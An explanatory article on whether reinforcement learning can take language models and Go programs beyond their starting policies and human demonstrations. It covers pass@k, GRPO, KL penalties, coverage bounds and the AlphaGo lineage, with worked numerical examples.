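# Do pre-training and demonstrations limit what reinforcement learning can discover?

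## What would it mean for a model to go beyond its training data?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of the strongest AI systems usually start by training a neural network to imitate people, using text, recorded games or recorded robot movements, and then apply RL to the imitator. Researchers disagree about how much RL can add. Some think it only makes an imitator more reliable at things it could already do. Others point to game-playing programs that found new strategies and passed human level. Researchers disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "beyond" to mean different things.

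### The stages of training

Training changes a model's *policy*, the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a policy might give "Paris" a probability of 95% and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a ten-token answer with 90% on each token comes up about 35% of the time. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different attempts. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*.

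*Pre-training* trains the policy to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

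*Demonstrations* are recorded examples of someone doing a task, such as a tutor's worked solution to an algebra problem or the transcript of a chess game. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the next-token training on demonstrations, usually questions paired with good answers. Training on answers from a stronger model is called *distillation*. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several small reasoning models this way, using answers from its large model R1.

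In RL, nobody shows the policy the answer. For example, a chess program can play a game and get a reward of 1 for a win. For language models, the most studied form is *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a checking program replaces a learned model of human preferences. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). In a simple version described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. In SFT, a demonstration can show the policy an answer that it would never have produced, but in RLVR the policy has to produce a correct answer in its own rollouts before training can make that answer more probable.

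### Three senses of "beyond"

The weakest claim is that a policy goes beyond its *starting policy*, the one from which RL began. R1-Zero did this. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without SFT, and the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. But the people who set the AIME knew every answer in advance, so they still outperform R1-Zero on this test, and none of its correct answers was new to the world.

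A policy can also go beyond its *best demonstrator*, and it can do so without any RL. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games from the Lichess server, keeping only games by players up to a certain rating. The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500. They managed this only at a very low sampling temperature, a setting that makes the network choose its most probable move nearly every time. Choosing that way works like a majority vote among the players in the data, and one player's blunder seldom coincides with everyone else's. The paper defines the feat, which it calls transcendence, as

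$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_i R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

where *R* is the average reward on a set of test inputs, *f̂* is the learned policy and the *fᵢ* are the demonstrators. There was no later training in this experiment, so no starting policy to surpass. Nor is 1500 anywhere near the limit of human chess (Lichess has enough players rated between 1900 and 2000 for other researchers to have trained a program on their games alone). Zhang and colleagues claim only that the vote removes scattered human errors, and their network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

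Much depends on the test inputs in that inequality, because "better than any human in the data" can be a modest claim if the test is broad enough. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) mentions a chatbot that can converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which hardly anybody can do. On a test that mixes the three subjects, the chatbot may well beat every individual whose writing it learned from and still lose to a specialist on each part.

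The strongest claim is that a policy goes beyond the *human record* by producing a solution that nobody had written down or carried out. Novelty alone is easy to achieve. Chess branches so quickly that no player's past games are likely to cover the positions that arise after about move 15, and even a beginner's clumsy game is usually new. The claim becomes interesting when the new solution also works, meaning that it wins or passes a check that earlier attempts failed.

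A model can produce an answer that no one has recorded before without surpassing its starting policy or the people in its training data. Suppose someone samples a base model a million times on an unsolved problem and a checking program accepts one of the answers. That answer is new, but no RL has taken place, so the model still has its starting policy. It may also do far worse than the mathematicians in its data on problems that they can solve.

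Some cases are borderline. Abreu and colleagues built artificial experts, each covering some of the links in a network of invented facts, and then asked questions that require one link from one expert and a second from another. No single expert could have answered correctly, although both links were in the data. Whether the answer counts as new depends on how much novelty one sees in combining known facts.

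### Counting solved problems: pass@k

The first sense of "beyond" is still ambiguous. A trained policy might succeed more often on problems that its starting policy sometimes solved, or it might solve problems that the starting policy never solved. Single-attempt accuracy goes up in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by allowing more attempts and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

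Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They show three problems that a single sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the third problem, 100 independent samples include at least one correct solution about 39% of the time.

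Making exactly *k* attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy reading. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* of samples for each problem (they used 200), count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* samples, drawn from the *n* without replacement, are all wrong. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − *c/n*)^*k*, treats *c/n* as the success rate and is too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, with *n* = 2 and *k* = 2. The true pass@2 is 75%. The simpler estimate gives 0%, 75% or 100% when zero, one or two samples are right. One right sample is twice as likely as either of the other outcomes, so the average is 62.5%. The formula above gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, and its average is 75%.

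In a toy case with two problems, the base model solves each in 1% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 50% |
| 69 | 50.02% | 50% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45 times as high as the base model, but from the 69th attempt on, the base model is ahead. The curves cross because pass@1 is the average success rate, which a 90% rate on a single problem can raise a lot, while pass@k at large *k* counts every problem with a success rate above zero as solved, however high or low the rate. After two or three attempts, the trained model has almost certainly solved the one problem it can solve, so more attempts add little. The base model keeps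 gaining slowly on both problems. Curves will therefore cross whenever training raises the average success rate but leaves the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in real language models.

Of the two toy models, the trained one is better for someone who needs one answer and has no way to check it, but the base model is better for someone with a reliable checker and the money for 256 attempts.

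The measure is also weaker in mathematics, where the checker often grades only the final number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. For this reason, Yue and colleagues read some of the models' written reasoning themselves. They trust the results on programming problems more, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

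### Zero, and too small to matter

The toy case is simpler than real models because its trained model *never* solves the second problem. A language model's last step, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that when the scores are finite, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer within the length limit has a positive probability too. The *support* of a policy is the set of outputs that it gives a positive probability. Under this strict definition, the support of an ordinary language model already contains every proof and every program that fits within the limit, so RL could never add anything to it.

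That reading is too broad to be useful. A policy that picked tokens uniformly at random would have the same support, and as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, it would also produce correct reasoning after astronomically many attempts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts.

Some answers do have a probability of exactly zero, but this comes from the sampling settings rather than the network. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues sampled with a common cutoff that keeps the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and discards the rest. A discarded token has zero probability at that step, so changing the cutoff changes which answers the same network can produce.

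Most of the debate is about *practical support*, the set of outputs that a policy produces within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *s*, then *n* independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. On a set of dice puzzles, the small model that Wu and colleagues used as their base solved none with one attempt each and all of them with 8,192, so whether it could solve them depends on how many attempts it was allowed. Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. After 8,192 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

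The toy case changes very little if the trained model solves the second problem once in a million attempts instead of never. Its pass@256 would still be 50%, and it would take millions of attempts to see a correct solution reliably. A claim that a model "cannot" solve something should therefore specify a number of attempts. Training usually involves only a small number of attempts at each question. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question when it trained R1-Zero, so a question that the policy gets right once in 2,700 attempts would produce a correct rollout roughly one in every 170 times it came up.

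### Three views of what RL adds

There are three broad positions. The first is that RL is limited to what the starting model can already do. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones, an effect called *sharpening*. Lambert describes a related "elicitation" view, in which later training draws out what the base model already holds, but he expects this view to remain correct only where that training is light. The second position is *composition*, in which RL combines skills the starting model already has. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the few tasks where RL did enable a model to solve new problems, since a model may get each operation right but rarely combine them all in one answer. The third position is that human data can limit what RL discovers. DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero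 on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration, and the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more generally that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience.

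## How can the starting policy limit what reinforcement learning finds?

RL learns only from the answers a policy produces, and at first, all of them come from the starting policy. If the starting policy almost never gives a good answer to some question, training may never reward that answer. How much this matters depends on how rare the answer is and how many rollouts the developers can pay for. It also depends on whether training on other questions makes the rare answer more common, and much of the disagreement is about that.

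### One training update

DeepSeek introduced a common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question in a batch, the policy writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

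where *G* is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Leaving out some refinements, the network's weights move in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Here π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the policy's probability of giving answer *yᵢ* to question *x*, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in weights that raises that probability fastest. Algorithms that work this way are called *policy-gradient* methods.

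Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. A single correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly than each of four correct answers. Lambert notes that, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly all the answers get right or nearly all get wrong.

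If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. DeepSeek's first version of GRPO scored answers with a learned reward model, whose graded scores rarely tie exactly, but ties are common with the 0/1 rewards of RLVR.

A policy that solves a question 1% of the time will produce at least one success in about 7.7% of groups of eight answers. If the rate is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a success. Larger groups raise these chances roughly in proportion to their size, but they also take proportionally more computation. With the 64 answers per question that DeepSeek used in that first version, the figures are 47% and about one group in 15,600. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, used 17,000 mathematics questions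 and 16 answers per question. A question with a one-in-a-million success rate would then need 62,500 passes through the set to produce one success on average, if its rate stayed the same.

The share of wasted groups varies by task. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality, and 15.75% of its 20,832 GRPO groups had no variation in reward. Those groups include ones where every answer did equally well and ones where every answer did equally badly, so the percentage doesn't show how many questions were too hard.

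The DAPO team filtered out both kinds of group and drew more questions until the batch was full. This saves computation on useless updates, but it does nothing for the hard questions. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, with a fixed group size the hard questions are the ones most likely to be thrown away, so training concentrates on questions of middling difficulty. Developers could instead keep sampling the same question until they have both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers this takes as

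$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

where *p* is the success rate. That comes to about 10 answers at *p* = 10%, 100 answers at 1%, and a million answers at one in a million.

### How training loses variety

The starting policy also influences which of several correct methods the policy keeps using after training. Suppose a question can be solved by two equally correct methods, and the policy uses method A in 10% of its answers and method B in 0.1%. Method A will appear in about 57% of groups of eight sampled answers, and method B in fewer than 1%. Training will reward A dozens of times before it first rewards B. Since probabilities add up to one, making A more likely makes other answers less likely, and B can lose probability even though it is correct. If a later question can be solved only by B, the policy may be worse at it than before training.

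Researchers track this loss of variety with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. In their first runs with GRPO, the DAPO team saw entropy fall quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. A group of identical answers also provides no training signal, because its rewards are identical.

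*DAPO* attributes part of the fall to *clipping*, a safeguard that GRPO inherited from an older algorithm called PPO. Developers often make several updates on the same rollouts, and clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by 20% since the rollouts were made. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is unaffected because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. At 20% per batch of rollouts, a token would take 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, and it would have to appear in successful answers each time. The tokens that hit the limit in *DAPO* had average probabilities below 0.2, which fits this account. But clipping can't be the cause everywhere. DeepSeek made only one update per batch in *DeepSeekMath*, so the limit never applied, because no token's probability had changed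 since the rollouts were made.

Yue and colleagues tested how much of the narrowing in their models came from lost entropy. They raised the sampling temperature of an RL-trained model, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched that of its base model. On one set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Given many attempts, the trained model then did slightly better than before but still worse than the base model, so they conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. The test is rough because a higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, including nonsense, and may not bring back a particular method that training has suppressed.

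Token entropy can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that after RLVR, some models' token choices became more varied while their final answers became less so. A model can reach the same answer through many wordings, so a developer who tracks only token entropy could miss the drop in answer variety.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting policy

Many RL methods include an explicit restraint. They charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is usually the starting policy. The charge is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Writing π₀ for the reference policy and *b* for the size of the charge, the objective for a single question is

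$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. A large *b* here means a strong penalty. *DeepSeekMath* writes *b* as β, but Wu and colleagues write it as 1/β, so a large β in their notation means a weak penalty.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

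where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the definition for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = *b* log[π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + *b* log *Z*. When this replaces *r*(*y*) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

$$b \log Z \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the optimum is π\*, which gives each answer its old probability times exp(reward/*b*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

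With a reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(1/*b*). At *b* = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at *b* = 0.04 it is about 72 billion.

| Starting success rate | Groups of 8 with a success | Optimum at *b* = 0.1 | Optimum at *b* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 99.55% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 125,000 | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
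| 1 in a billion | 1 in 125 million | 0.002% | 98.6% |

With *b* = 0.1, the penalty alone can prevent a rare answer from becoming common. Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited samples would raise a one-in-a-million success rate to only about 2%, because a larger shift would add more penalty than reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. The comparison is rough, since GRPO rescales its rewards within each group, but at about that strength the penalty would allow near-certain success on the same question. The policy would still have to produce the answer first, and only about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples would contain it.

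DeepSeek's algorithm can also replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, and the odds can then multiply again. At *b* = 0.1, a second round would raise the 2.2% to 99.8%.

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so methods A and B would keep their ratio of 100 to 1, and the success rate on a question could never fall. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as a varied one. A KL penalty did not protect variety in an experiment by Yue and colleagues, although the formula gives reason to expect that it would. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the share of problems solved in one attempt hardly changed, but the share solved within 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty. A real training run can end up far from the formula's optimum because it uses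 only a sample of answers and all questions share the same network weights.

Narrowing doesn't require the penalty either. The DAPO team left it out, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting policy. Yue and colleagues found that their base models also overtook models trained without the penalty.

### Coverage and the cost of search

A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, as explained above, and multiplying a positive number by exp(reward/*b*) can't make it zero. So no answer is strictly out of reach. Wu and colleagues describe how training can raise an answer's probability from negligible to high enough that people observe it. RL is limited by the amount of sampling it needs, which depends on *coverage*, the probability the starting policy gives to good answers.

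Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved several results about this cost. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the optimum under the KL penalty and the starting policy:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A small *C* means good coverage. Informally, *C* is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting policy to get a high reward by chance. In the example with *b* = 0.1, a starting success rate of 1% gives a *C* of about 100. A rate of one in a million gives about 21,600 rather than a million, because the penalty limits the optimal policy's success rate to about 2%. With rewards between 0 and 1, *C* cannot exceed *e*^(1/*b*).

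Their main theorem counts the samples that an algorithm must draw to get close to the optimum. Unless it has at least an eighth of all possible answers scored, the number of samples must in the worst case be at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{1/(2b)},\; e^{b^2 d/2}\right\}$$

where *d* is the number of features described below. When *d* is large and the penalty is weak, this amounts to *C*, so no algorithm can avoid the cost of poor coverage.

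The proof uses a case with one question and one hidden good answer. An algorithm can find that answer either by guessing the network's weights, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with *d*, or by drawing about *C* answers from the starting policy.

The theorem assumes that each answer is represented by a fixed list of *d* numerical features and that training adjusts only one weight per feature, which is like training only the last layer of a network. It also assumes that such weights can express the optimal policy, and that the algorithm can learn an answer's features only by sampling that answer. Developers of reasoning models usually train all the layers, on thousands of questions. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that for any algorithm in this setting there is some problem on which poor coverage makes it slow, but it doesn't show that a given set of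 mathematics problems is of that kind.

Foster and colleagues consider the work of sampling answers separately from the work of scoring them, which matters when scoring requires a slow proof checker or a human expert. Standard algorithms such as PPO sample from the current policy, so with poor coverage they may have to score a huge number of answers as well as sample them. An earlier algorithm, XPO, chooses informative answers to score, and the number it needs doesn't depend on *C*, but nobody knows how to run it in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues show, assuming a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, that no algorithm can be efficient in both respects if it explores only with policies of the kind it is training. Their own algorithm draws many answers from the starting policy and scores only those whose features differ from the ones already scored. It needs few scores,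 but the number of answers it samples still grows with *C*.

### Why the same prior helps and confines

Yue and colleagues offer a less formal explanation for the limits they observed. RL programs for Go and Atari games often start from random play and keep improving. Language has exponentially more possible actions than those games, so a language model with random weights would almost never write a correct answer, and RL would have no successes to reinforce. The *prior*, meaning the tendencies a model learned in pre-training, makes sensible answers common enough for RL to begin.

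The same prior guides nearly all the exploration. Answers that depart from it are usually invalid or meaningless and earn a low reward. Training therefore makes successful answers within the prior more likely and failed answers outside it less likely, so the policy ends up close to where it began. Yue and colleagues call the prior a "double-edged sword". They suggest distillation from a stronger model as a temporary workaround, since it supplies a better prior.

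They present this as a possible cause and don't test it directly. The argument holds where useful departures from the starting policy's usual answers are so rare that sampling hardly ever produces one, and how rare they are may differ between subjects and models. Policy gradients don't penalise an answer for being unusual, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group an especially large advantage, so if one unusual answer in a hundred worked, training would pick it up quickly.

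Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, accept that RL on language models has mostly refined existing abilities, but attribute this to the input the models work from. A chess program works from the current board, whereas a language model works from a growing record of everything it has written so far, including detours and mistakes. They illustrate the difference with a ten-step combination lock, where each step has a right and a wrong action and a wrong action sends the program back to the start. They trained two small networks on it from scratch. The network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the network given the list of its past actions had still not reached the end after 800,000.

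Neither network had any pre-training, so human habits can't explain the failure. The first network received only ten different inputs, and once it had learned the right action at position seven, it could use that action whenever it got there. For the second network, the same position could come with many different histories. The lock is a toy problem and the networks are nothing like language models, but the result shows that progress on one part of a task has to carry over before it can help with the rest.

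### Easier problems as a way to harder ones

The success rate on a hard question can rise before the policy first solves it, because training on other questions changes the same network. The calculations so far left this out and treated the rate as fixed until then. Suppose a hard problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the policy gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. The success rate on this problem is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An easier problem with five steps of the same kind has a success rate of 3.1%, so 22% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and training can start on that problem. If practice on it makes the policy better at the individual steps, the success rates change as follows.

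| Success rate per step | 5-step problem | 20-step problem | Groups of 8 with a success on the 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 131,000 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 97% |

When the success rate per step rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate on the hard problem rises by a factor of more than 100,000, even though the policy may never have solved that problem in training. A developer who measured only the starting policy's success on the hard problem would have judged the problem hopeless. Concentrating on questions of medium difficulty could help here because they prepare the policy for harder ones, although *Reinforce-Ada* treats this concentration as a defect. Some developers deliberately use a curriculum that goes from easy to hard.

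The theorem by Foster and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its hard case has only one question and so no easier one to learn from. Another of their results supports the idea by showing that the coverage ratio can be at most 2 for every single token yet at least 2ᴴ for a whole answer of *H* tokens. Likewise, in the 20-step problem, a perfect policy is only twice as likely as the starting policy to get any one step right, but about a million times as likely to get them all right.

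Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose efficiency depends on the smaller, token-level ratio. The algorithm must be able to restart from partly finished answers, and the model must be able to express the optimal policy token by token with the given features. They call the result a proof of concept. The basic form of GRPO can't exploit this token-level structure within a single question, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. An attempt with 19 right steps and one wrong one gets the same reward as an attempt that is wrong throughout.

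The example also depends on the hard problem being made of familiar steps. Suppose instead that only the first 19 of the 20 steps are familiar, and the last is an idea that the policy has once in a million attempts, even when every earlier step is right. The success rate then starts at about two in a trillion. Practice on problems that don't need this idea could perfect the other 19 steps, but the success rate would rise to one in a million at best, unless the practice also happened to make the idea more likely.

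## What happened when game-playing programs learned without human games?

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built strong programs for the board game Go both with and without human games, so Go offers some of the clearest evidence on whether starting from human games limits what a program later learns. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every possible sequence of moves.

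### AlphaGo's human start

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the first AlphaGo's policy network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games it had not seen, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then trained a copy of this network with policy-gradient RL. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When neither network looked ahead, the RL-trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

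AlphaGo also had a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team instead had the RL policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

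In a match, a tree search combined the two networks. The search worked better with moves suggested by the human-trained policy than with moves from the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues presume that people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. A search needs several good candidates to compare, so a stronger policy can be less useful to it. GRPO can cause the same loss of variety in language models.

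### How tree search improves a policy

A tree search explores possible continuations from the current position in many short simulations. At each position *s* along the way, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network estimates who is winning, and the search uses this estimate to update *Q* for every move on the path. (The first AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game.) At first the search mostly tries moves to which the policy network gives a high probability.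 As the counts grow, *Q* has more influence on which moves it tries.

Suppose a position has only two moves. The policy gives move A a probability of 99% and move B 1%, but A leads to an even game (a value of 0) and B wins three times out of four (a value of 0.5). Let *c* be 1, let an untried move start at *Q* = 0, and suppose the value network is always right. The search tries A 99 times before the second term for B overtakes the one for A. The 100th simulation tries B and finds its value of 0.5, and every later simulation chooses B. After 1,600 simulations, B has 94% of the visits.

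The search therefore turns a policy that almost never plays B into one that nearly always does. Policy-gradient RL would have to sample B, play the game to the end and win, and would then raise the probability of every move in that game, good or bad. The search compares the moves at one position directly, before the program plays either.

The policy still limits the search. If it gave B a probability of 1 in 10,000, the search would first try B at about the 10,000th simulation, so a search with 1,600 simulations would never try it. Search also can't help if the value network misjudges the positions that B leads to.

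### Move 37

In March 2016, a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo won the second game, in which its 37th move, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, surprised the professionals commenting on the match. DeepMind later reported that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

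During a match, a program has enough time to examine even a move that a human would be very unlikely to play. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, could run 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds on one machine, or about 240,000 a minute. The search could then select the move if its estimated results were good enough.

Move 37 is a clear case of a system that started from human games departing from human practice. The program's search found the move, and a value network trained on the program's own games helped to evaluate it. The move isn't an example of policy-gradient RL making a rare action common. AlphaGo Lee was similar in most respects to the 2016 program, whose search used the human-trained policy to suggest moves. If AlphaGo Lee's search did the same, that policy still gave the move a very low probability when AlphaGo played it. We also can't tell from one move how often AlphaGo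 departed from human practice, or how much stronger those departures made it.

### AlphaGo Zero started from random play

The next program used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. A single network with random initial weights produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate. The program played against itself, using tree search to choose every move, and training adjusted the network to reduce

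$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of that result. In the second term, *p* is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of simulations that the search gave that move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.) The second term is the same kind of loss that trains a network to imitate people, except that the search provides the demonstrations. In the two-move example, training would push the network's probability for B from 1% towards 94%. The next search would start from this better policy and could improve on it.

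During training, AlphaGo Zero could examine moves to which its own network gave almost no probability. At the position where each search began, the program mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, weighting the network 75% and the noise 25%. The noise was concentrated on a few moves. On an empty board, it typically raised about seven randomly chosen moves to a probability of 1% or more, so any particular move was raised this much in roughly one search out of 50. A search with 1,600 simulations would then usually examine the move, even if the network had given it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search could still reject the move if it turned out to be bad.

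After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. During training, it found at least five of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later it played previously unknown variations more often. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

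Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using mostly amateur games from KGS. They then tested this network and AlphaGo Zero's networks on a separate set of professional games. The table gives each network's depth as a number of blocks.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
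| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. (A sentence in the paper gives this the other way round, but its own table shows the lower error for self-play.)

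The figures on move prediction give only modest support to Silver and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A network trained without human games chose the professional's move about half the time, only five percentage points less often than a network trained on human moves. The larger and stronger self-play network matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller one. Much of how humans play Go seems to be good play that another learner will rediscover, so a program can be far stronger than people and still make many of the same moves.

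### What else differed between the versions

DeepMind (2017) said AlphaGo Zero was strong because human knowledge no longer constrained it. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded more generally that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". But DeepMind had changed several things at once. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

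| Program | Human games in training | Handcrafted inputs | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

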